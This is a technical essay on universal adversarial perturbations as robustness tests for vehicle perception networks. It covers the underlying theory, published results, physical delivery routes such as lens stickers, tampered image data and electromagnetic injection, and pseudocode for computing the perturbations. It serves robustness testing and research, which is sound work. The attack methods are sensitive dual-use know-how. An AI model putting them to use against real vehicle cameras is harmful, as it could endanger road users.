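# Universal adversarial perturbations as a robustness test for vehicle perception

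## Perception networks and perturbations that work on most images

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern of pixel changes that alters a neural network's output for most images it is added to. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) first described such patterns, for networks that classify photographs. Automated vehicles use closely related networks to recognise roads, cars and pedestrians, and in 2022 a group of researchers proposed using universal perturbations to test these networks' robustness. The tester computes a pattern, adds it to recorded camera images, and measures how much the network's output worsens.

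### What a perception network produces

An automated vehicle plans its path from a description of its surroundings, such as the extent of the drivable road or the position of a pedestrian. The environment perception function produces this description from raw sensor data. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sensors. Radar is already common in production cars. Lidar measures distances with laser light and detects obstacles. Cameras capture lane markings and traffic signs, and supply the images for more general recognition tasks.

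Deep neural networks now do much of that recognition. Object detection puts a box around each car or person and names its class, while depth estimation gives a distance for every pixel. Semantic segmentation labels each pixel with one class from a fixed list (road, car, pedestrian and so on), producing a coloured map of the scene. Bär and colleagues concentrate on segmentation because cameras cost less than lidar and produce less data. Other tasks are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks on traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and lidar perception.

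One example is ICNet, a compact segmentation network that Bär and colleagues ran on Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 street images with a correct label for every pixel. Each image is 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, or about two million in total. ICNet computes a score for every class at each pixel and labels the pixel with the highest-scoring class. It processed roughly 19 to 26 frames per second, depending on the graphics card.

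The standard measure of quality for such a map is the mean intersection-over-union, or mIoU. For a single class, one counts the pixels that the network labels correctly (true positives, TP), those it wrongly assigns to the class (false positives, FP), and those it misses (false negatives, FN):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose 100 pixels belong to pedestrians and the network marks 80 pixels as pedestrian, 60 of them correctly. The IoU is then 60 / (60 + 20 + 40), or 50%. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes, so pedestrians count as much as road surface even though road fills far more of the picture. ICNet reached an mIoU of 67.26% on the Cityscapes validation images.

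### From one image to most images

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a network's output wrong. Training minimises a loss, a number that grows with the network's error. Attacks can use the gradient of the same loss, which shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the error. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks, moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss.

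Gradient-based perturbations do much more damage than random noise of the same strength. Marvin Klingner and Tim Fingscheidt compared the two in a chapter of Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben (2022), *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*. Random noise with a typical size of one grey level, on a scale from 0 to 255, left a Cityscapes segmentation network with 98.6% of its original mIoU, while the gradient-based pattern left it with 51.0%. At eight grey levels, the figures were 44.7% and 9.6%. Strong noise also does damage, but at low strength the damage comes almost entirely from the direction of the change.

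These perturbations were image-specific, each computed for one picture, which limits how an attacker could use them on the road. Bär and colleagues point out that with a camera running at 20 frames per second, an attacker would have only 50 milliseconds to compute a new perturbation for each frame. A universal perturbation is computed beforehand, so the attacker only has to add the same stored numbers to each frame while the vehicle drives.

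### The definition and its two settings

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation by two conditions. Let *x* be an image from a distribution μ of images, *k(x)* the network's output for it, and *r* the perturbation. Then

$$\|r\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

$$P_{x \sim \mu}\big(k(x + r) \neq k(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The first condition caps the size of the pattern at the perturbation budget ε. The second defines "most". With δ = 0.2, the output has to change for at least 80% of the images. The tester chooses ε and δ, so neither is a property of the network. The result also depends on the image distribution μ. A pattern that works on 90% of holiday photographs may not work on 90% of motorway frames at night, so a claim of universality means little unless it specifies the images it covers.

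The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the whole pattern with one number. Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The maximum norm (p = ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change in one place if the rest of the image changes little.

Under the maximum norm, a common budget is ε = 10, about 4% of the scale, so a patch of asphalt with a grey value of 120 ends up between 110 and 130. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the result "quasi-imperceptible", which is fair for most photographs, though the perturbation is easier to see on a smooth sky than on gravel. Their Euclidean budget of 2,000 is also about 4% of the average image norm in their data, which is about 50,000. Unlike a maximum-norm budget, however, a Euclidean budget does not carry over to other image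 sizes. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, 2,000 amounts to roughly five grey levels per value, but over a full Cityscapes frame it amounts to less than one.

Mummadi (2019) found in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that universal perturbations must be clearly perceptible to fool a network that has been trained on perturbed images (adversarial training).

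For classification, the fooling rate measures the second condition. It is the share of images whose predicted class changes when the perturbation is present. Because it compares the network's predictions with and without the perturbation, it needs no correct labels, and it also counts the occasional wrong prediction that becomes right. For segmentation the fooling rate is nearly useless, because with two million labels per frame, almost any disturbance changes a few. Researchers instead report the mIoU under perturbation, or the fraction of the original mIoU that remains.

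A few more terms describe the conditions of an attack. In a white-box test the tester has the network's architecture and weights, and in a black-box test has neither. The source model is the network on which someone computes the perturbation, and the target model is the network under test. White-box tests normally use one network for both roles. When they are different networks and the perturbation still works, it has transferred. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, whereas a targeted attack aims at one particular wrong output, for instance a street map with no pedestrians in it. (The "target" in "target model" has nothing to do with this; both kinds of attack have a target model.)

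### The discovery

Before 2016, each known perturbation was made for one image, and there was no strong reason to expect that a single pattern, a universal perturbation, would work on thousands of unrelated photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their patterns by going through 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and adding small corrections to the pattern. They then tested each pattern on 50,000 validation images that they had not used to compute it. The fooling rates on those images were as follows.

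| Network | Maximum norm, ε = 10 | Euclidean norm, ε = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

No network resisted the perturbations under either norm, but the ranking of the networks depends on the norm. VGG-16 appears to be one of the more robust networks under the maximum norm but is the weakest of the six under the Euclidean norm. Ranking perception networks by a single figure can therefore be misleading.

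Computing the perturbations also took little data. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, changed GoogLeNet's prediction on more than 30% of the validation set. Processing the images in a different order gave clearly different perturbations for the same network, all within the budget.

These six classifiers are now old. In 2025 Senih Avdovic and Stefan Ulbrich, at the Technische Universität Darmstadt, ran the original algorithm on four newer, compact networks. Their project summary, HKHLR's *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, reports effective patterns for all four, given enough training images. It also calls the weakness a fundamental problem of neural networks. Four small classifiers are limited evidence for so broad a claim, but they do show that the weakness isn't confined to the 2016 generation.

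Image classification also differs from the perception that driving requires. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues soon extended the attack to networks that label every pixel in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017). Universal attacks on segmentation have still been studied less than those on classification. *PB-UAP* (2024), which presents a newer attack of this type, describes the research as limited.

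### Why one pattern can serve for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. An image with *d* pixel values is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a classifier divides that space into regions, each assigned to one class, with decision boundaries between them. To change the output for one image, a perturbation has to push its point across a boundary. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) explain in their survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, that the shortest push is perpendicular to the nearest boundary. A universal perturbation has to push thousands of points across their boundaries with the same step.

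If the boundaries around different images faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one. In theory, a random perturbation that fools a given image is about √d times as long as the shortest one that does, which comes to roughly 20,000 for these ImageNet networks. (With *d* around 150,000, the shortest perturbation for a single image would have a length of only about 50.) The universal perturbations had a length of 2,000, which is far longer than a perturbation made for one image but about a tenth of the length that unrelated boundaries would require.

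The boundaries must therefore have something in common, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for it in CaffeNet. For many validation images, they computed the shortest perturbation, which gives the direction the local boundary faces. They scaled these directions to equal length, made them the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values, which show how strongly the columns concentrate along a few shared axes. The values fell off quickly, while those for a matrix of random directions fell off slowly. This means that most of the boundaries face along a small set of common directions in a very high-dimensional space.

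To test whether shared directions matter without relying on the attack algorithm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues picked a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 strongest shared directions and added it to new images. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector of equal length from the full space. The computed universal perturbation reached 85% because the algorithm searches for the most damaging direction. The increase from 10% to 38% is good evidence that shared directions help explain why universal perturbations work. However, the researchers claim only that these directions are a partial cause, and they measured the boundaries of only one classifier.

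A second regularity appeared in GoogLeNet, which assigned the perturbed images mostly to a few "dominant labels" out of 1,000 categories, although the algorithm did not require this. *Universal adversarial perturbations* suggests that these labels may occupy large regions of the image space, so shifting different images in the same direction tends to move them into one of those regions.

If the geometric account is right, a universal perturbation is attractive as the basis for a test because it shows that the boundaries line up across the data, which is a property of the network as a whole. An image-specific perturbation shows only that one photograph lies close to a boundary.

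### The proposal to test vehicles with it

In *Improving Transferability of Generated Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Image Classification and Segmentation*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2022) developed universal perturbations that transfer better between networks, tested them on ImageNet and Cityscapes, and recommended them for evaluating the robustness of environment perception functions in automated vehicles. The work is a chapter in a volume edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues, which grew out of KI Absicherung, a German project in which 24 partners from industry and research worked on safety arguments for AI in highly automated driving. The editors go further in their introduction, writing that the chapter's attacks "should not be missed in any test suite" for such functions. Their endorsement is not fully independent, since Tim Fingscheidt is also an author of the chapter.

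The reason Hashemi and colleagues give is that the perturbations are effective. They do break networks, and a test that nothing ever fails would be worthless. But breaking networks is what an attack is for, and a safety test needs to do more. The pattern is optimised against a neural network, while rain, dirt on the lens and low sun are not. A vehicle might drive safely for years with a network that fails under the perturbation, and a network that withstands it might still miss a pedestrian in fog. Before anyone uses the result in a safety argument, they need to know whether this is a fair test of a perception function.

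## Deciding what the test stands for

Whether a universal perturbation is a fair test depends on the test's purpose. A tester may want, for example, to imitate an attacker, to look for a fault common to many camera frames, or to compare versions of a network under the same stress. The computation can be identical in all three cases, but the purpose determines which patterns are admissible and what claim a given drop in mIoU supports.

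### Three purposes

A test that imitates an attacker needs a threat model, which according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) typically consists of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a car, the goal might be to erase pedestrians from the segmentation map, the knowledge might be a copy of the network's weights, and the capability might be five minutes alone with the parked vehicle. The test may then use only perturbations that this attacker could introduce into the image. They needn't be faint, since usually nobody watches the camera feed of a moving car. A failure supports the claim that this attacker can corrupt the perception output, but doesn't by itself show that the attacker can cause a crash.

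A search for a shared fault tests only the network. The tester wants to know whether the network's decision boundaries also line up across road scenes. The tester can use any pattern within the perturbation budget, even one that no attacker could deliver, and white-box access helps because it makes the search stronger. The resulting claim is that a single perturbation of this size makes the network fail on a stated share of the tested frames.

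Searching for a universal perturbation can also hint at why a network fails. Metzen and colleagues computed a pattern that made a network output one fixed, false street scene. The pattern locally resembled that scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where buildings and fences were to appear. They suspect that the pattern exploits the network's tolerance of contrast changes, which is normally desirable but may let faint structure in the noise outweigh the strong structure of the real image. An engineer can investigate this hypothesis whether or not an attacker exists.

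Comparing versions of a network is a more modest use of the test. If a supplier wants to know whether retraining has changed a network's robustness, the norm, budget, images, algorithm and computing effort all have to stay the same. Reusing the old pattern takes little computation and is repeatable, but that pattern fits the old network best, so the new version may look better only because it hasn't been attacked with a pattern computed for it. Computing a new pattern for each version is fairer. Even then, the result is relative and holds only for this procedure. The 2016 ImageNet results showed that changing the norm can be enough to reorder the networks.

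### Why an attacker would want one reusable pattern

Bär and colleagues argue that a camera running at 20 frames per second leaves too little time to compute a new perturbation for each frame. The case for treating universal perturbations as realistic attacks rests largely on this argument.

Their measurements support this. At the speeds they report for ICNet, one pass through the network took roughly 38 to 53 milliseconds, and the attacker has 50 milliseconds. Computing a gradient requires a forward pass and then a backward pass, so even a one-step attack would probably miss the deadline on that hardware. Their iterative attack takes 12 steps at ε = 10. Their universal pattern, also at ε = 10, removed pedestrians and cars from the segmentation maps of all four street images they show. They computed it from the network without using any street images.

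However, the timing argument weakens with every generation of graphics cards. Metzen and colleagues give a reason that does not depend on hardware speed. Anyone who places a perturbation in the physical world has to choose it before knowing what the camera will record, so it cannot depend on the image. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) assumes a similar attacker, who doesn't know the inputs in advance, can only add a pattern to them, and cannot prevent the pattern from changing before it reaches the network.

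Metzen and colleagues raised the main objection themselves in 2017, when they conceded that their method does not directly allow a physical attack because the adversary has to control the digital image precisely. They added that nobody had yet presented a practical attack of this kind on an automated driving system. Yan and Yin's later table of about 50 classic attack methods still does not list universal perturbations as physical, a label they give to only two methods.

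This objection seriously weakens the timing argument. An attacker who lacks the time to compute a perturbation for each frame must already be able to alter the vehicle's image data. Someone with that access could replace the frames with recorded video or falsify the network's output, without computing a perturbation at all. A faint pattern is the better choice only if the attacker wants to conceal the tampering, which is a real but narrow motive. Metzen and colleagues have in mind hiding it from people monitoring the system. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Auto-driving Threat*, add accident investigators, who might be unable to establish afterwards that anyone had tampered with the images.

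### Routes into the image

Whether an attacker can deliver a universal pattern depends on where the pattern enters the system. The lens, the sensor, the data link and the image signal processor sit between the scene and the network. The image signal processor turns raw sensor values into a picture by interpolating colours, adjusting brightness and reducing noise. Each stage the pattern passes through can alter it.

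**Tampered image data.** The attacker controls software or hardware inside the vehicle and adds the pattern after the camera's processing, so it keeps its exact position and values in every frame. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that adds the pattern inside the accelerator, the chip that runs the network. Malware or a hidden circuit (a hardware trojan) switches it on, and detectors that inspect the incoming image miss it because the image is still clean at that point. The paper demonstrates the attack on several networks by simulating the chip design together with its software. This shows that the mechanism works, though it is weaker evidence than an attack on a physical car. An ordinary universal perturbation models this route faithfully, but the scenario's weakness is that an attacker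 with such access could also use cruder attacks.

**Shared perception data.** Vehicles may one day exchange trajectories, vehicle states and even sensor data to build a fuller model of the road. Bär and colleagues call this cooperative perception a weak spot because an attacker could use it to send adversarial examples to every vehicle in range. The attacker would need control of a participating vehicle, a server or the radio channel. Bär and colleagues do not demonstrate the attack, and whether it would work depends on what the vehicles exchange. If they send camera images, the perturbation would remain in them, though compression may damage it. If they send only lists of objects, there is no image to perturb, and the attacker would invent or delete an object instead.

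In an electromagnetic injection attack, a transmitter near the camera can disturb its electronics without touching them. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* that the camera sends each image row as a packet, and that the interference makes some packets go missing, which leaves coloured strips across the reassembled picture. They cite earlier work in which a device the size of a credit card, placed close to a car's camera, could trigger the attack while the car was operating.

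Recording real attacks of this kind is expensive, so Liao and colleagues simulated the strips by swapping green values with red or blue ones in the affected rows. To check the simulation, they took 300 real attack images (100 photographs at three power levels) and drew the same number of simulated strips in the same positions on the original photographs. Twelve object detectors lost similar amounts of accuracy on both sets, and no difference was statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the sets are equivalent, but the losses also rose in the same way with attack strength.

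They then ran three driving networks on 10,000 street images. The table below shows the loss in accuracy relative to images without an attack, averaged over the three networks. Detection accuracy is the mean average precision, which falls with both missed objects and false alarms. Drivable-area accuracy is the mean intersection over union (mIoU).

| Strips per image | Vehicle detection, highway | Vehicle detection, city street | Drivable area, highway | Drivable area, city street |
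|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 22% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| 7 to 12 | 53% | 36% | 8% | 7% |
| 13 to 20 | 71% | 59% | 14% | 13% |

Detection degraded far more than drivable-area segmentation. But Liao and colleagues found images in which the network began to label the oncoming lane as drivable, an error that a modest drop in mIoU does not reveal. The detection task covered only vehicles, so the figures don't measure missed pedestrians.

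A faint universal pattern is a poor model of electromagnetic signal injection. The strips this attack produces are vivid, nobody optimised them against a network, and the change they cause depends on the colours already in the scene. However, *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that earlier experimenters injected arbitrary patterns into images from CCD sensors, a type still common in science and industry, with almost pixel-level control. For CMOS sensors, the other main type, it describes effects such as a changed traffic-light colour. If attackers gained the same precision over a car's cameras, they could deliver a universal perturbation from outside the vehicle. Researchers are also working on countermeasures, for instance in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026).

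A sticker on the camera lens is the closest physical equivalent of a universal perturbation, because it moves with the camera and so stays in the same place in every frame. The attacker needs brief access to the camera. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a mostly translucent sticker over a lens and made a classifier mistake objects of one class for another class of their choosing. Xu and Singh describe the sticker's design as a small grid of dots.

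Pixel-fine noise would not work here because anything on the lens is far out of focus and reaches the sensor as soft blobs. Li and colleagues therefore alternated between adjusting the pattern to fool the classifier and adjusting their model of which patterns a sticker can produce in the camera. They limited the attack to what the camera could capture, whereas most of the literature uses a norm. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a later variant that places a colour film in front of the lens. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes another that uses translucent stickers with raindrop-like patterns, which would hardly attract attention on a car.

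The camera's image processing can determine whether such an attack works. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* reports an attack, using a different physical method, that fooled a classifier when the images came through one image signal processor but not when they came through another. To make a claim about physical attackers, a tester therefore needs the production camera with its production settings.

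Attacks that place patches or light in the scene require the least access, because anyone can stand beside a road. Liao and colleagues list stickers that make a network misread a stop sign, road markings that steer a car in the wrong direction, and lasers that change the apparent colour of a traffic light. *GhostImage* (2020) describes a projector that shines an image of a stop sign into a camera. The image appears in a lens reflection, and the detector YOLOv3 recognised it as a real sign.

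A patch does not stay fixed in the image. It moves, grows and tilts as the car approaches, and the whole camera chain acts on it. It is also plainly visible, so its budget is an area rather than a number of grey levels. A full-image universal perturbation cannot stand in for it, and a tester who worries about patches should test with patches. (Whether a patch made for one network works on another is a separate question.)

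### Patterns that survive a change of position

Standard universal perturbations are fragile. Xu and Singh computed them for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and then moved, turned or stretched the pattern slightly before adding it to the images. They also built patterns to withstand such changes. In the notation of the definition above, with *T* a random transformation, they look for the pattern *r* that solves

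$$\max_{\|r\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; P_{x,\,T}\big(k(x + T(r)) \neq k(x)\big)$$

The ordinary problem is the special case where *T* changes nothing. The algorithm draws a batch of images and 738 random transformations, averages the loss over all combinations, and moves the pattern a small step in the direction that raises this average. After each round, it trims the pattern back to the perturbation budget. It stops when enough transformed copies of the pattern still work.

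The number 738 comes from a statistical bound. To estimate a share to within ψ, with probability at least 1 − φ, it is enough to draw

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\varphi}$$

samples. With both values at 0.05, *n* is 738. Xu and Singh claim the formal guarantee only for simple cases such as uniform random noise, and treat the results for rotations and shifts as empirical.

The next table shows the share of transformed copies that succeed. A copy succeeds if it changes the prediction for more than 60% of the test images.

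| Random change to the pattern | Standard pattern | Transformation-robust pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 20° | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| Shift by up to 2 pixels in each direction | 35.9% | 97.1% |
| Rotation and scaling by up to 5° and 5%, with changes in brightness and contrast | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| Rotation by up to 10°, with small shifts, shear, scaling, and changes in brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 86.4% |

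The most informative row is the two-pixel shift, which pushed almost two thirds of the standard patterns below the 60% mark, although a person could scarcely notice the difference. Standard patterns therefore model tampered data reasonably well, but they are a bad model of anything a camera sees through its lens.

An attacker may not know in advance what will happen to the pattern. To allow for this, Xu and Singh trained a pattern on random combinations of general colour, spatial and frequency changes. It succeeded in 78.8% of trials with simulated fog, 81.0% with motion blur and 73.3% with JPEG compression, none of which were used in training. A pattern trained only on rotations, shifts and similar changes succeeded in 37.3% of trials with JPEG compression. This suggests that compression alone would not reliably protect vehicles that share camera images.

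Xu and Singh tested their image attacks only digitally because they lacked the equipment to print high-resolution transparent stickers, and they used whole-image classifiers, not street segmentation. Their physical experiment used radio to attack a network that predicts channel conditions at a 5G base station. The robust pattern lowered the prediction's signal-to-noise ratio by a median of 4.06 decibels, compared with 1.91 for a standard universal pattern and 1.84 for random noise. This confirms, at least for radio, that real transmission can remove almost all of a standard pattern's advantage over random noise, and that an attacker can regain it with a robust pattern. It is still unknown whether the same is true for a camera on a moving car.

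### The dispute over abstract budgets

Most research on universal perturbations still specifies a norm and a budget without naming an attacker, and there is a good case for this approach. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that a defence needs a stated threat model even if its motive has nothing to do with security. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because anyone can paint the whole image black. A limit such as "no more than 10 grey levels per value" is precise enough for others to check. A small budget also makes the right answer clear. If a person can still easily see the pedestrian, a network that no longer labels them is wrong. With a large, visible change, the tester first has to argue that the scene remained recognisable.

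Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that such rules rarely match a real threat. They ask anyone who studies a set of attack rules in a security context to give at least one sufficiently motivating example, at minimum in rough outline. Their objection holds fairly well for automated driving. Stickers, patches and coloured strips all exceed a budget of 10 grey levels somewhere in the image, and they cannot produce most of the patterns that the budget allows. The budget fits tampered data, though the attacker's only reason to respect it there is to avoid notice.

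One remedy is to replace the norm with limits taken from the application. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) do this for credit records, network traffic and industrial sensors. The features in such data depend on one another, so a careless perturbation can produce an impossible record, such as one whose debt-to-income ratio contradicts its debt and income. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier errs and the altered record still satisfies the constraints. They regard images as free of such explicit constraints, but a camera does impose some, because a dot on the lens has to appear blurred and a corrupted packet affects a whole row of pixels. A tester imitating an attacker could apply the same success criterion using the camera's constraints.

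The choice of threat model also affects what engineers build. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Xu and Singh trained one network against transformation-robust universal patterns and another, by the standard method, against image-specific ones. The robust universal patterns succeeded against these networks in only 0.4% and 0.2% of trials, respectively. But the first network classified 90.1% of normal images correctly, while the second classified only 83.5% correctly. If a perception network showed a similar gap, training it against image-specific patterns would protect it from an implausible attacker but cause more errors in ordinary traffic.

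I would not read this as a reason to abandon abstract budgets, because Gilmer and colleagues limit their demand to security research.

A test that looks for a shared fault or compares versions of a system needs a clear, repeatable rule more than a realistic attacker. Problems begin when one pattern has to serve two purposes at once.

Hu and colleagues computed a single distortion that shifts pixels slightly and spoils the output of RainCCN, a network that removes rain from camera images. They present it both as a possible attack and as a model of sensor degradation, but they tested neither on a real vehicle. The output's similarity to the clean image, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.81 to 0.49 under the computed distortion but only to 0.67 under a random one. The random figure is the better guide to degradation because sensor wear isn't optimized to cause the most damage. The two distortions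 had similar effects on an object detector working on the cleaned images, raising its identification error from 0.05 to 0.09 with the computed distortion and to 0.08 with the random one.

A test plan can avoid this confusion by fixing the purpose first and deriving the rest from it.

| Purpose | Admissible perturbation | Budget | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating an attacker | Only what a named attacker can deliver by a stated route, including the effects of the camera's processing | Limits of the route, such as sticker area, signal power or patch size; ε only for tampered data that has to escape notice | This attacker can corrupt the perception output under the tested conditions |
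| Finding a shared fault | Any single pattern within the budget, computed with white-box access, whether or not anyone could deliver it | A norm and an ε small enough that a person still reads the scene correctly | One pattern of this size breaks the network on a stated share of these frames |
| Comparing versions | A fresh pattern for each version, from the same algorithm, images and computing effort | The same norm and ε for every version | One version keeps more of its performance than another under this procedure |

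## Computing one perturbation for many images

A tester wants a pattern close to the most damaging one the test's rules allow. None of the usual algorithms guarantees this for a deep network, and some come much closer than others. On well-known ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 10 grey levels, published average fooling rates range from about 40% to 93% across methods, so a fooling rate reflects the algorithm as well as the network.

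### Why random noise is no substitute

Take a model that reduces an image *x* to a single score, *w·x*, by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. Adding a pattern *r* changes the score by *w·r*, whatever the image. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$w\cdot\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)=w\cdot x+\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

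Every term now pushes the score the same way. With random signs most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is only

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

or ε times the Euclidean norm of *w*. If all *d* weights are equally large, the computed pattern moves the score √*d* times as far as the random one. A Cityscapes frame at half resolution has 1,024 × 512 × 3 = 1,572,864 values, so the ratio is about 1,254. A computed pattern of one grey level would then have the same effect as random noise of 1,254 grey levels, on a scale that ends at 255.

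Equal weights are the extreme case. If only one value in a hundred had any weight, the ratio would fall to about 125.

If the linear model has two classes, split at a score of zero, a universal pattern that raises every score can change the class of images below zero, but it moves the others further from the boundary. This limit hardly matters with 1,000 classes, because pushing every image towards one class changes almost all predictions. The dominant labels that appeared in GoogLeNet resemble this effect.

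In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the fixed *w*, but it differs from image to image and changes as the pattern grows. This makes the advantage over random noise smaller, though it is still large. On CaffeNet, the pattern fools the network on 85% of images, compared with 10% for random noise. The four families of algorithm below differ mainly in how they find one pattern that works for thousands of different gradients. All four need white-box access because they compute gradients through the network.

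### Adding up single-image corrections

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the pattern one image at a time, using DeepFool, an earlier algorithm that looks for the shortest push that changes one image's label. For a linear score with its boundary at zero, that push is

$$\Delta = -\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, takes this step, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. The universal algorithm wraps a loop around it:

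```
r = 0
while the fooling rate on the training images is below 1 - δ:
    for each training image x:
        if k(x + r) = k(x):                  # x is not fooled yet
            Δ = shortest push that changes the label of x + r
            r = project(r + Δ)               # back to the budget
```

The projection replaces a pattern that has grown too large with the closest one inside the budget. Under the maximum norm, it clips each value to the range from −ε to ε. Under the Euclidean norm, it scales every value down by the same factor.

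Like the fooling rate, the loop doesn't need correct labels, but it does need many images. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the loop beat a method that uses no images only when the training set was large, for example at least 10,000 images for networks such as GoogLeNet. It is also slow. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) timed it with 10,000 images on a single graphics card at just under an hour for VGG-F and almost four hours for GoogLeNet.

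The loop's main weakness is that it computes each correction for a single image. A correction that pushes the second image across its boundary can bring the first one back, and the projection may then remove part of both corrections. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the loop is not guaranteed to reach its target. If it does, it stops, even if a stronger pattern exists within the same budget. This stopping rule is reasonable for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who were looking for a sufficiently small pattern that works. In a robustness test, however, the resulting fooling rate is a lower bound on the rate achievable within that budget.

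### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Shafahi and colleagues drop the single-image corrections and treat all the training images as one optimisation problem. With ℓ as the loss and *N* training images, they look for the pattern that solves

$$\max_{\|r\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\{\ell(x_i+r),\,\beta\}$$

The cap β limits how much any one image can add to the average loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it has no upper limit. Suppose one pattern raises the loss on one of ten images to 40 and leaves the other nine at 0.1, for an average of 4.09. A second pattern raises the loss on all ten to 3, so the network gives each correct class a probability of about 5%. Without a cap, the first pattern has the higher average, although it fools the network on only one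 image. With β = 9, its average drops to 0.99, below the second pattern's 3. On Inception-v3, capping the loss at 9 produced a stronger attack than leaving it uncapped.

The algorithm computes the gradient on a small batch of images at a time:

```
r = 0
repeat for a fixed number of passes over the training images:
    for each batch B:
        g = average gradient of the capped loss over B, with respect to r
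        r = r + step · sign(g)
        cut every value of r back to the range from -ε to ε
```

The update is the linear example again, with the batch's average gradient in place of *w*.

Shafahi and colleagues ran this method and the original loop for ten passes each on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 10. They measured accuracy on the validation images.

| | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
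| Accuracy without a perturbation | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy with the original loop's pattern | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy with the gradient-ascent pattern | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Computing time, original loop | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Computing time, gradient ascent | 482 s | 953 s |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy more than the original loop did, in a fraction of the time. Accuracy fell by 50 percentage points against 29 on GoogLeNet, and by 48 against 35 on VGG-16. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the original loop, which had half as many images as in the 2016 experiments and might have improved with more passes. But a test with a fixed computing budget also has to limit images and passes.

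The training loss strictly speaking requires correct labels, but a tester without them can use the network's own predictions on the clean images instead, so any recorded drive is usable.

With a poor choice of optimiser, this method often produces a weak perturbation without any sign that a stronger one exists. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues attacked one network with four update rules, all at ε = 8. The network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly. Plain gradient steps reduced its accuracy to 42.6%, while the sign-based rule above reduced it to 13.8% and the two other rules (momentum and Adam, a widely used optimiser) to about 13%. Someone who had tried only plain gradient steps would have thought the network three times as accurate under attack as it was. The convergence guarantee for such methods doesn't prevent this error, because for a deep network it ensures at most a pattern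 that no small change improves, and a much stronger one may exist.

### Patterns computed without images

A supplier may hand over a network but keep its training images. *Fast Feature Fool* was the first method for this case. With no images there are no labels to change, so Mopuri and Garg feed the pattern itself into the network and try to excite the layers inside it as strongly as possible. They expect that the same pattern, added to a photograph, will set off so much spurious activity that the real features no longer determine the output. With *a<sub>i</sub>(r)* as the mean activation of layer *i* when the input is only the pattern, they minimise

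$$L(r)=-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}a_i(r)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log a_i(r)$$

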